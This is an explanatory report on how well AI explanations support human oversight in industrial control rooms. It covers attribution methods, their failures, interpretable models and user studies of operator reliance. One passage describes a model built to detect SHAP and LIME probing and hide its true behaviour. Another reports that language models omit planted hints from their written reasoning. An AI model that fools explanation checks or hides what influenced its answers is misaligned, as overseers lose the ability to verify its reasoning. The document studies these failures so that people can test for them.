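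Deletion tests may not measure what engineers assume. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated signals of 150 time steps in which only one stretch distinguished the two classes. Because they knew where that stretch was, they could score an attribution both by whether it marked it correctly and by whether deleting the marked points lowered the model's confidence. The two scores often contradicted each other and correlated only weakly.

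If a network needs only the first half of a pattern to recognise it, an attribution that marks only that half is faithful to the network but misses part of the pattern in the data. Tests that delete parts of the signal can also mislead, because a signal with gaps is unlike anything in the network's training data. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also warns that such tests have severe limits as measures of faithfulness. *xaitimesynth* (2026) offers standalone software that generates signals with known answers. A supplier could use it to test an explanation method before applying the method to real machines. The artificial signals are much simpler than those from a plant, so a failure on them would be more informative than a success.

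Another approach is to rebuild the model's output from the explanations and measure how closely the result matches. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), SHAP scored highest. LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single input, scored lowest, 0.26 below SHAP on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the model. LIME's score changed by more than 0.2 depending on how the study combined its explanations, while SHAP's barely changed. This supports SHAP as a summary of what a model computes, but doesn't show whether its explanations are true of the machine.

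### When the methods disagree

An engineer who doubts one explanation chart may run a second method and, if the two disagree, has to decide which to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often met such disagreements. The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets, checking whether the methods chose the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same sign.

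Agreement between methods varied widely. On a network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs divided into regions, SHAP and LIME agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation close to zero. In an online study of how people resolve such conflicts, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no rule in 86% of responses. The figures don't transfer to sensors because the data concerned defendants, borrowers, news and photographs, but people who work with sensor data probably also lack a principled rule for resolving conflicts.

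In the chemical plant example, the conclusions people draw depend heavily on how they read the scores. For fault 11, integrated gradients and SHAP had the same top three inputs, but integrated gradients ranked the cooling valve first and SHAP ranked the reactor temperature first. For the feed fault, the stripper's temperature has the second-largest SHAP score by absolute size, but the score is negative, and Gravanis and colleagues did not list it among the most important inputs. The disturbed feed enters at the stripper, so an engineer who ranked inputs by absolute size would have looked in the right part of the plant. This may be a coincidence, because the scores had been normalised, which makes the meaning of a minus sign less clear.

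Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different properties of the same model, and they can also agree when both are wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. This would spare engineers some confusion, but it would also remove a warning that an explanation may be wrong, because agreement between two methods is no longer independent confirmation when the developer has trained the model to produce it.

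Suppliers could also make explanations misleading on purpose. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others that deliberately produced misleading explanations from SHAP and LIME. These methods feed a model impossible combinations of readings. A developer can build a model that detects these combinations and gives innocuous outputs for them, but treats real inputs differently.

Suppose the compressor's supplier also sells repairs, and its model raises the estimated risk whenever the service contract is about to expire. With this trick, the chart could still attribute the estimate entirely to vibration. The owner would be more likely to notice by comparing the model's estimates for real records that are nearly identical apart from the contract date. The demonstration shows that such deception is possible, but not that industrial suppliers practise it.

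### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Even a correctly calculated attribution may not support the conclusions people draw from it. Suppose a compressor's vibration rises from 2 to 5 mm/s and, independently of the other readings, this adds 4.5 points to its estimated risk. Two different models could produce this attribution. In the first, each extra mm/s adds 1.5 points. In the second, the risk climbs by 3 points per mm/s up to 4 mm/s, then falls by 1.5 points between 4 and 5 mm/s. If the operator slows the machine and vibration drops to 4.5 mm/s, the estimated risk falls by 0.75 points in the first model but rises by 0.75 points in the second.

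Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They imagine someone who sees only an input's share and has to decide between two possibilities, for instance that raising the input would raise the output or lower it. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting one possibility when it is true, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is false. The theorem states that

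$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Linear means that when a model is a sum of separate curves, each input gets the share that its own curve would give it. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, such as 2 mm/s when the operator asks about 4.5 to 5.5, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough to bend freely outside that range, as neural networks can.

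The guarantee also covers the worst case, because the reader's rule must work for every model in the family. Linear models are exempt, and so is a model that the developer has constrained to never lower the estimate when vibration increases, since this rules out the second model in the example. But then the engineer knows the direction before anyone calculates a share, so the attribution adds nothing to the answer.

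The team then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them from a plant, to test whether real networks avoid the worst case. SHAP and integrated gradients still performed close to chance. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did better, but on images every method performed at about chance level.

The practical remedy is to run the model itself at twenty vibration levels between 4.5 and 5.5 mm/s, which takes a computer almost no time and shows the operator how the output changes with vibration.

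### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Many of these problems disappear if people can read the model itself. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of opaque ones with explanations attached. Her argument can be set out in four premises:

1. People responsible for serious decisions need to be able to check the real reasons for them.
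2. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
3. An explanation that is usually faithful may be wrong in the case at hand, and its reader can't tell when.
4. With structured data and meaningful inputs, interpretable models seldom lose much accuracy.

An engineer could reject the first premise and rely on thorough testing, which raises the question of whether testing can show safety without an explanation. The second premise is too strong. A counterfactual for the compressor, such as "the warning would clear at 3 mm/s", describes very little of the model, but it can be exactly true, and one run of the model can confirm it. The third premise is better supported, because the deletion tests and the theorem both show that attributions can fail in ways a reader wouldn't notice from the chart.

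The fourth premise matters most in practice, because an owner might reasonably accept a worse explanation to avoid losing a lot of accuracy. Wala (2024), in *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, describes a comparison by Zschech and colleagues on 12 datasets. Additive models, which give each input its own readable curve, did best on five of them, and the differences from opaque models were tiny. The comparison used the developers' recommended settings throughout, so careful tuning might change the ranking. Wala prefers interpretable models for critical infrastructure, but still considers them generally weaker on highly complex tasks.

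A small difference in accuracy can be expensive when failures are rare. The compressor's usual 2% risk means about 20 failures in 1,000 periods of 72 hours. A model that misses four more of them than its rival, with no other difference, is only 0.4 percentage points less accurate. But a missed failure costs 2 million euros, compared with 200,000 for a planned stop, so the four extra misses add 7.2 million euros. The owner should compare the models by the cost of their errors rather than by average accuracy.

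Rudin's recommendation seems right as a starting point for tables of sensor readings. An owner should have the supplier build a good interpretable model first, and accept an opaque one only if it avoids substantially more losses on data that neither model has seen. The power-grid example is encouraging, because the decision tree trained to imitate the controller kept the simulated grid running more often than the original network did. The recommendation is less clearly right for raw vibration signals, which contain thousands of values per second. Engineers can first reduce these signals to a few meaningful quantities, such as overall strength and the frequencies at which a damaged bearing vibrates, but doing so may discard a pattern that a neural network would have used.

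An interpretable model also shows only how the model works, which may differ from how the plant works. If it happens to use thermometer A, engineers can see this at once, but the choice between A and B is still arbitrary. The clogged filter is missing from an interpretable model too. Rudin's approach largely ensures that the explanation describes the model, but engineers still have to diagnose the machine.

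It is harder to build a readable model for images, because a single pixel has no meaning that a person could check. Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, and reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. A similar system could show an inspector which earlier crack a new one resembles. But a neural network still calculates the resemblance, so two patches may match because of lighting or texture that the inspector doesn't notice. Such a model is easier to question than an ordinary network, but a person can't read it like a rule list.

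The fourth premise currently fails for language models, because nobody has produced a model that writes and answers questions nearly as well and that a person can follow from input to output. A defender of Rudin's position can reply that a control room doesn't need a language model for the decision itself. The owner could use an interpretable model to estimate the risk and a language model only to find the relevant page in the manual, where the operator can check the result.

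### Reasons written by a language model

Developers have started to give language models the larger role of interpreting attributions. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) notes that turning a SHAP chart into a recommendation to replace a cutting tool takes expertise that a typical machine shop may lack. It uses a language model to turn such evidence into advice. This fills a need but adds a second source of error. The chart may misdescribe the wear model, and the text may add a cause that the chart doesn't contain.

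Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each new word depends on the text so far, so the written steps can influence the answer and often improve it. But the calculation that produces each word happens inside the network. Training rewards plausible text and correct answers, which doesn't guarantee that the written steps include everything that influenced the answer.

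Researchers usually test whether an explanation is true to the model by adding a cue that sways the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models became more likely to choose A for new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

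Newer models have since replaced both, and exam questions with planted hints are very different from control-room work, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to a current product. The concern remains even as models become more capable. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability, which is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing, had fallen in its model GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because reasoning that is true but very brief can also be hard to monitor. For an operator, low monitorability and low faithfulness both make the text a weaker check on the advice.

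At the compressor, the planted influence could be a note in the shift log that management would prefer to keep the machine running. An assistant that read the log might advise against stopping and justify this by citing stable seal pressure. That explanation could be entirely correct and still omit the note that changed the advice. The owner can test for this before installation by asking the same question with and without the note, repeating each version many times because a language model's answers can vary.

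The same approach works for a language model that only puts attributions into words. The tester swaps the shares of vibration and seal pressure and asks for a new text. If the new text still gives vibration as the main reason, the model is describing what usually goes wrong with compressors instead of tonight's estimate.

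## Whether explanations help people decide

An operator can read a faithful explanation of the 9% estimate for the compressor, understand it, and still make the wrong decision. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations lead to better decisions, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measure. The most useful measure is appropriate reliance: following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

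### Reliance, trust, acceptance and satisfaction

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. A busy operator may follow a system they distrust, and an operator who trusts the system may overrule it after a colleague at the machine phones. Acceptance means agreeing to use a system or agreeing with a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right. Satisfaction is the person's opinion of the explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, describes earlier reviews that list satisfaction, trust, appropriate trust and task performance as separate measures.

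Studies in industry often measure attitudes, probably because a questionnaire is much easier to arrange than a test with known answers. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed maritime professionals and found that trust in a collision-avoidance assistant stayed stable across scenarios, while ratings of its explanations varied more. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a dashboard with a language-model interface for industrial tasks and asked participants how willing they would be to rely on each for later decisions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found no significant difference in overall self-reported trust among three kinds of AI support. None of these measures shows whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice.

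To measure that, researchers can record a person's decision before and after they see the advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people watching for cyberattacks on drones, does this with two measures, which in their usual form are

$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right}}$$

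$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong}}$$

Someone who always follows the system's advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so neither is enough alone. Both also exclude cases in which the person and the system make the same mistake from the start.

The measures work only on cases with a known answer, which are rare in ordinary work at the compressor. An owner would have to use a simulator or old records of faults that engineers later diagnosed.

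### Why fewer errors can cost more

Average accuracy can hide a harmful change in reliance. Suppose a system's advice is correct 90% of the time. An explanation raises operators' acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 92%, but also raises their acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 60%. Rejecting correct advice causes 1 unit of harm, and accepting wrong advice causes 10.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
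|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 0.9 × 15% = 13.5% | 0.9 × 8% = 7.2% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 0.1 × 40% = 4.0% | 0.1 × 60% = 6.0% |
| All errors | 17.5% | 13.2% |
| Expected cost per decision | 0.135 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.535 | 0.072 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.672 |

With the explanation, the operators make about a quarter fewer errors, but the expected cost rises by about a quarter. Researchers who reported only accuracy would therefore recommend the explanation.

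In general, let $a$ be the share of advice that is right and $k$ the cost of accepting wrong advice relative to rejecting right advice. If the explanation raises acceptance of right advice by $\Delta_r$ and of wrong advice by $\Delta_w$, it lowers the expected cost when

$$a\,\Delta_r > (1-a)\,k\,\Delta_w$$

With the numbers above, this holds only if $k$ is below 3.15. At a cost ratio of 10, the owner would have to improve the model until its advice was right more than 96.6% of the time for the explanation to be worthwhile.

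The ratio also depends on what the system advises. When it advises the operator to keep the compressor running, accepting wrong advice leads to a failure that costs 2 million euros, and rejecting right advice leads to a needless stop that costs 200,000 euros. This gives the ratio of ten in the table. When the system advises stopping, the costs are reversed, because rejecting right advice leads to the failure. With the same acceptance rates, the explanation would reduce the expected cost from 1.39 to 0.78 units. The same chart could therefore be worth showing when the system advises stopping, but harmful when it advises carrying on.

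### Alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The experiment closest to a control room used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 participants into four groups of 23. The first group had a basic alarm display and paper procedures. The second also had a filter that removed less critical alarms, and the third had this filter with the procedures on screen. The fourth had everything the third had, plus AI support that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and gave a shortened list of steps for the current situation.

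In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the AI support used a probabilistic model, based on expert knowledge and physical equations, to identify the fault and a range of suitable control settings. A reinforcement-learning program then calculated an exact setting. The screen showed the exact setting only if it fell within the range, and otherwise showed just the range.

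Each participant handled three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The third was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms. Only a field operator could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

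Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 people. Compared with the third group, those with AI support reacted and recovered faster in both tank scenarios, faced fewer alarms and performed better overall. In the second scenario, their settings were also more accurate and the consequences for the plant were less severe. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the group with AI support acknowledged more alarms, which the researchers elsewhere treat as a possible sign of poor awareness. The researchers made 34 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance, and this could be one of them. The faster recovery in the easier tank scenarios is much less likely to be due to chance.

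Simple alarm filtering helped more during the flood of alarms. Fewer people in the second group than in the first let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm, although the second group's control settings were less accurate. An owner worried about emergencies might therefore gain more from filtering alarms than from adding a recommendation.

The findings on workload are less clear. Abbas and colleagues compared 47 people with and without the AI panel, apparently from the third and fourth groups of the same experiment. People with the panel reported a lower workload and reacted faster, but had less situational awareness (their grasp of what the plant was doing), although the paper's abstract reports that awareness increased. Overall performance was better without the panel, whereas Amazu and colleagues found it better with AI support in the two easier scenarios. Abbas and colleagues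 averaged each person's results over all scenarios, which may partly explain the conflict. They present the group differences as averages on a chart, without significance tests, so the lower awareness is a concern but not an established effect.

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. Experienced operators might have needed the panel less or questioned it more. The experiment also tested the diagnosis, consequences and instructions together. No group received the instructions without the reasons, so the results are evidence for this kind of decision support but don't isolate the effect of its explanations.

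### Factory workers who could check the answer

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of the explanation alone at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Workers had 35 minutes to look for defects in 200 photographs of circuit boards. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting where the defect might be. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference in their performance should have come from the heatmap or from chance.

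The results for the 48 workers in the final sample strongly favoured the heatmap.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of the rates for faultless and defective boards) | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Average time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

Workers with heatmaps were better both at accepting the AI's correct advice and at rejecting its wrong advice, with no significant difference in speed. On average, they also did slightly better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

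The evidence on wrong advice is limited because the published figures imply that the score was wrong for only five of the 200 boards. The improvement in overruling it therefore depends on how recognisable those five mistakes were. Defects were also more common than in normal production, at 14% of the boards, which may have kept the workers alert. The team excluded six of the original 56 participants for running out of time and two for approving every board, but reached the same conclusion when it repeated the analysis with all eight included.

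Senoner and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. With heatmaps, balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, and radiologists followed correct advice 82.1% of the time instead of 72.4%. But they overruled only 50.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 57.7% without them. This resembles the worked example, in which an explanation makes all advice more persuasive.

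The published figures imply that the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, or 90%, the same rate as in the example. By the same formula, the heatmaps would be worth having unless accepting wrong advice did more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. But this calculation combines false alarms with missed lesions. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmaps reduced false alarms without changing how many lesions the radiologists missed. A hospital would want to see those two results separately, and the compressor's owner would want separate figures for missed failures and needless stops.

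### Controllers and operators in other industries

Air traffic controllers have commented in detail on AI advice in their work. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed controllers two programs, Hawk and Falcon, directing simulated traffic and asked them to think aloud. Hawk followed rules, while Falcon optimised the plans of several aircraft together. When an aircraft was selected, the display highlighted the other aircraft that limited its options. It also listed the programs' instructions and, for Falcon, drew the planned routes.

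The highlighting helped controllers find faults in the programs' reasoning. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but a controller objected that the speed difference was 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". On another occasion, Hawk kept directing an aircraft that the controllers would already have returned to its own navigation, and they couldn't work out why. Falcon's display gave them more information but was harder to interpret. The controllers' trust fell when a program repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, even though they could see what it was doing.

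A loss of trust can be good if the program deserves less trust. However, the controllers only watched and commented, so the study shows that they could criticise the advice but doesn't show whether they would have made better decisions with it. The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues don't state how many controllers took part.

Evidence from the other control rooms is even weaker. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the use of AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy", so there has been little to test in practice. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) studied how people judge an AI system that fails to detect people on the track. The 33 participants in one of its experiments came from a university's volunteer pool, so they don't represent train drivers or dispatchers.

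Cho and Lee (2026) observe in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that AI models diagnose faults in nuclear plants well, but that researchers have said little about how to present the results to operators. Abbas and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a system that identified the right procedure for an abnormal situation. The system reduced errors and decision time by 25% each. Like the formaldehyde experiment, this one suggests that advice can help newcomers but does not show how experienced operators would respond to the system's explanations.

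### What hundreds of other experiments show

There are more experiments in other fields, but they are less relevant. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores, so tasks with different units can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g$ = −0.23).

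Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem, because the analysis compared experiments that included explanations with others that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Senoner and colleagues, by contrast, varied only the heatmap within one task. The average effect could also be near zero because some explanations helped and others did harm.

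The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered far more. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both ($g$ = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI ($g$ = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

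A later analysis by the same team was more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI such as language models. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better ($g$ = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation.

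That finding should change an owner's view only a little. The team calls it exploratory and says it doesn't establish a cause. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. A paragraph of reasons written by a language model is also very different from a chart of sensor contributions. The results of the two analyses are more consistent in showing that people with AI support commonly outperform unaided people but do not commonly outperform the AI alone.

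### Why the results conflict

Whether people can use the explanation to check the answer accounts for much of the conflict. At Siemens, the heatmap marked a spot on the board, which the worker could compare with a picture of a faultless board. If the spot looked normal, the advice was probably wrong. People recruited online improved by 6.3 percentage points and factory workers by 7.7, which suggests that the comparison needed little specialist knowledge. A highlighted shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge, because the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

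The compressor's attribution chart is closer to the X-ray, because it shows the operator that vibration matters most but not whether the bearing is failing. A live reading from a second vibration sensor, or a button that sends a technician to listen to the machine, would let the operator check the advice. An explanation without such a check can still make the advice seem better founded, which can lead operators to accept more of it whether it is right or wrong.

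Verification also takes time. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) measured how often 18 people classified tasks correctly in two-minute rounds with different numbers of tasks. The results roughly fitted a model in which each task took 12 seconds, which leaves time for ten per round. If reading an explanation added 3 seconds per task, people would have time for only eight. This may be one reason the AI panel helped with a single tank fault but not in the alarm flood. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites earlier studies that link both harder tasks and more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance.

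Expertise helps people recognise a bad reason. The air traffic controllers knew from experience that a 12-knot difference didn't matter, while a student might have accepted the program's caution. But experts don't always rely on AI appropriately. The radiologists had 13.5 years of experience on average, but they overruled less of the wrong advice when they saw heatmaps. In the bird and hotel experiments, the important factor seems to be people's expertise in the particular task relative to the AI's.

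The last condition is that the person knows something the model doesn't. Suppose a technician knocked the compressor's vibration sensor loose that afternoon, and the operator knows it. The 9% estimate alone wouldn't remind the operator of this, but a chart showing vibration's contribution would. Without the vibration reading, the model's estimate is 3%, well below either threshold for stopping, so the operator can have the sensor fixed and keep the machine running. Even a simple attribution can therefore change the decision for a good reason. If the operator has no information beyond the model's inputs and can't judge those inputs better than the model does, the chart can't show them when to overrule it.

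### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who used it missed events that it failed to announce, and followed wrong recommendations even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted the computer.

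The compressor's operator could make both mistakes. They might stop the machine on the model's advice without checking the seal pressure. Or they might not look at the vibration trend as it slowly rises overnight, because the screen still shows the usual 2% and no warning has appeared. An explanation attached to the warning could help only in the first case, because in the second there is no warning to explain. The owner therefore needs routine checks of the machine that don't depend on the model.

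Accepting advice without checking it can be reasonable. If a system is right 97.5% of the time, as the quality score at Siemens was, and a check takes an hour, following the advice may be the best policy. Skipping the check becomes a bias when it would take little effort compared with the possible loss. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, participants with the AI panel looked more at its suggestions than at the full procedures during critical alarms. This could have been automation bias, but it could also have been a sensible way to save time, since the suggestions were good.

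Relying on advice for years may also weaken the skill people need to check it, which would make human oversight less effective. Single-session experiments can't measure this effect. The maritime professionals' concerns included both over-reliance and loss of expertise.

### Designs that make people check

One remedy is to show the model's uncertainty. If the compressor's estimate of 9% could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, the screen could show that range as well. Both the 8% and the 10% thresholds fall within it, so the operator would know that the model can't settle the decision and that another measurement is worth taking. The range helps only if it is accurate and the operator can understand it, and some mine operators in the EXPLAIN Project had trouble with such ranges. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing confidence either, though a confidence figure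 may do little unless operators have a procedure to follow when it is low.

In interviews for *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), several participants said that explanations increased their trust, and one felt more confident by the third use. Participants who saw the same kind of display had very different attitudes. One worried that blind reliance could spread planning errors and harm patients, while another said "I trust the system." Greater confidence would be a benefit only if their decisions also improved, which interviews can't show.

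In another design, the operator looks at the trends and records their own judgement, "stop" or "keep running", before seeing the model's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two similar ones, which made people wait for the advice or showed it only on request. The three designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. If an owner chose a screen by asking operators which they preferred, the owner might therefore pick the one that leads them to check the advice least.

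Judging first is practical when the warning comes at 20:00 and the operator has six hours to decide. It would work poorly in an alarm flood, when every extra step delays the response. The owner could also use the operators' initial answers for both reliance measures, as long as it kept those answers out of performance reviews.

The system could also show explanations selectively. Earlier studies found that fluent, supportive explanations make people believe wrong advice, so *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests giving them only when the user's trust is low. This is meant to keep people from rejecting good advice without persuading those who already accept too much. In a control room, the system would have to estimate the operator's trust during the shift, which raises the problems of workplace monitoring again. Hiding reasons from an operator who asks for them would also be hard to defend, so the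 system should be selective only about explanations the operator hasn't requested.

Giving the person and the AI different parts of a decision may be more promising than having both make all of it. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, both made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts. These showed a small gain over the better of the two working alone, but it was not statistically significant. The 2026 analysis also linked dividing the work to better results, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the two. At the compressor, the model could track sensor trends while the operator checks whether the sensors work and what maintenance has been done, since the model has no data on either.

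An owner can test any of these designs in a simulator by deliberately giving operators some wrong advice. To detect with reasonable confidence that an explanation raises acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 60%, the test needs roughly 100 independent responses to wrong advice with the explanation and 100 without it. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, as in normal use, that would take about 2,000 recommendations. The owner can shorten the test by including more wrong ones, but operators who notice many mistakes will probably become more suspicious than they would be on a normal shift, which would make the explanation look safer than it is.

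## What makes human oversight effective

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, override or stop a system in time. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, but putting a person in front of a screen doesn't guarantee it. An operator who can tell right advice from wrong can protect people only if they also have the time and permission to act, and another course of action to take.

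### Approving, supervising and setting limits

A person can oversee a system by approving each action, which suits decisions that are few and slow. If a grid program proposed 200 switching actions in an eight-hour shift, the operator would have 2.4 minutes for each, even with no other work to do, and would probably start approving them without reading them.

A supervisor instead lets the system act and steps in when something looks wrong. This takes less effort, but the system continues unless stopped, so a supervisor who is distracted for ten minutes lets through every error made in that time.

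People can also set limits before the system runs. The compressor's owner might let a learned controller vary the machine's speed between 80% and 95% of its maximum, forbid it to restart the machine after an emergency stop, and have separate equipment enforce both rules. These limits hold however fast the controller acts and do not depend on an operator staying alert, but they protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw.

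Many installations combine these forms. At the ENEOS Materials distillation column, interlocks set the limits and operators supervise, but nobody approves individual valve movements.

### Five conditions for catching an error

The usual argument for keeping a person in the loop is that the person will catch the system's mistakes. It depends on five premises:

1. The person notices that something is wrong.
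2. They understand the problem well enough to judge it.
3. They have time to act.
4. They have the authority to act.
5. They have a better alternative than the system's choice.

All five premises have to hold at once. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the person would prevent only about 59% of the errors (0.9⁵). The table applies the premises to the compressor and to two power grid tasks: relieving an overloaded line and disconnecting a line after a short circuit (protection).

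| Premise | Compressor (hours) | Grid congestion (minutes) | Grid protection (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | If a warning or a routine check prompts them | The overload, yes; a poor remedy, less reliably | Only afterwards |
| Understands | With a maintenance engineer's help | Partly, by running a simulation | Only afterwards, from recordings |
| Has time | Yes at 20:00, barely at 01:50 | For one overload, perhaps not for two | No |
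| Has authority | Depends on who may spend 200,000 euros at night | Usually, within operating rules | Over the settings, in advance |
| Has an alternative | Stop, slow down or inspect | Other switching actions, or changes in generation | None at that moment |

At the compressor, the operator's authority to stop the machine may be the weakest point. Most 9% warnings would not be followed by a failure even if the machine kept running. If managers judge operators by results, an operator who stops the machine will usually look wrong and will learn not to stop it. The owner can prevent this by stating in writing that the shift operator may stop the machine above a certain estimate without asking anyone, and that needless stops will not count against them.

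The main difficulty in managing congestion is time. If an overloaded line will disconnect in ten minutes and the remedy takes three minutes to carry out, the operator has seven minutes to decide. Investigating the alarm might take 2.5 minutes and simulating the proposed remedy another two, for a total of 4.5. A second overloaded line would raise the total to nine minutes, and the operator could no longer check both. Software that proposes remedies in three seconds reduces the time needed to find a remedy, but not the time needed to check it. Oversight that works in calm conditions can therefore fail in a major disturbance, when mistakes matter most. Rejecting a poor remedy also achieves little if the operator has no other, which is a good reason for tools such as GridOptions to offer several.

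Grid protection acts too fast for a person to intervene. Protective equipment typically clears a short circuit in about a tenth of a second, while people need about twice that just to press a button in response to an expected signal. Engineers oversee the equipment by calculating its settings in advance, testing it and studying the recordings after a fault. This works well because the equipment follows fixed rules that they can test against known types of fault. If a learned model made the same decision, no supervisor could catch its mistakes in time, and safety would depend entirely on the limits placed on the model.

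### The ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the first two premises tend to weaken as automation improves. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, which are often the hardest, to the operator. Owners also ask a person to check the work of a system they installed because it does the job better than a person.

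Operators also lose the practice they need for the work that remains. Someone who adjusts a process every day learns how it responds and remembers procedures by using them. An operator who has spent years watching a controller do this must take over when it can't handle a situation, usually one that is unfamiliar and changing fast. Bainbridge noted that early automated plants benefited from operators who had once run them by hand, and warned that the next generation wouldn't have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

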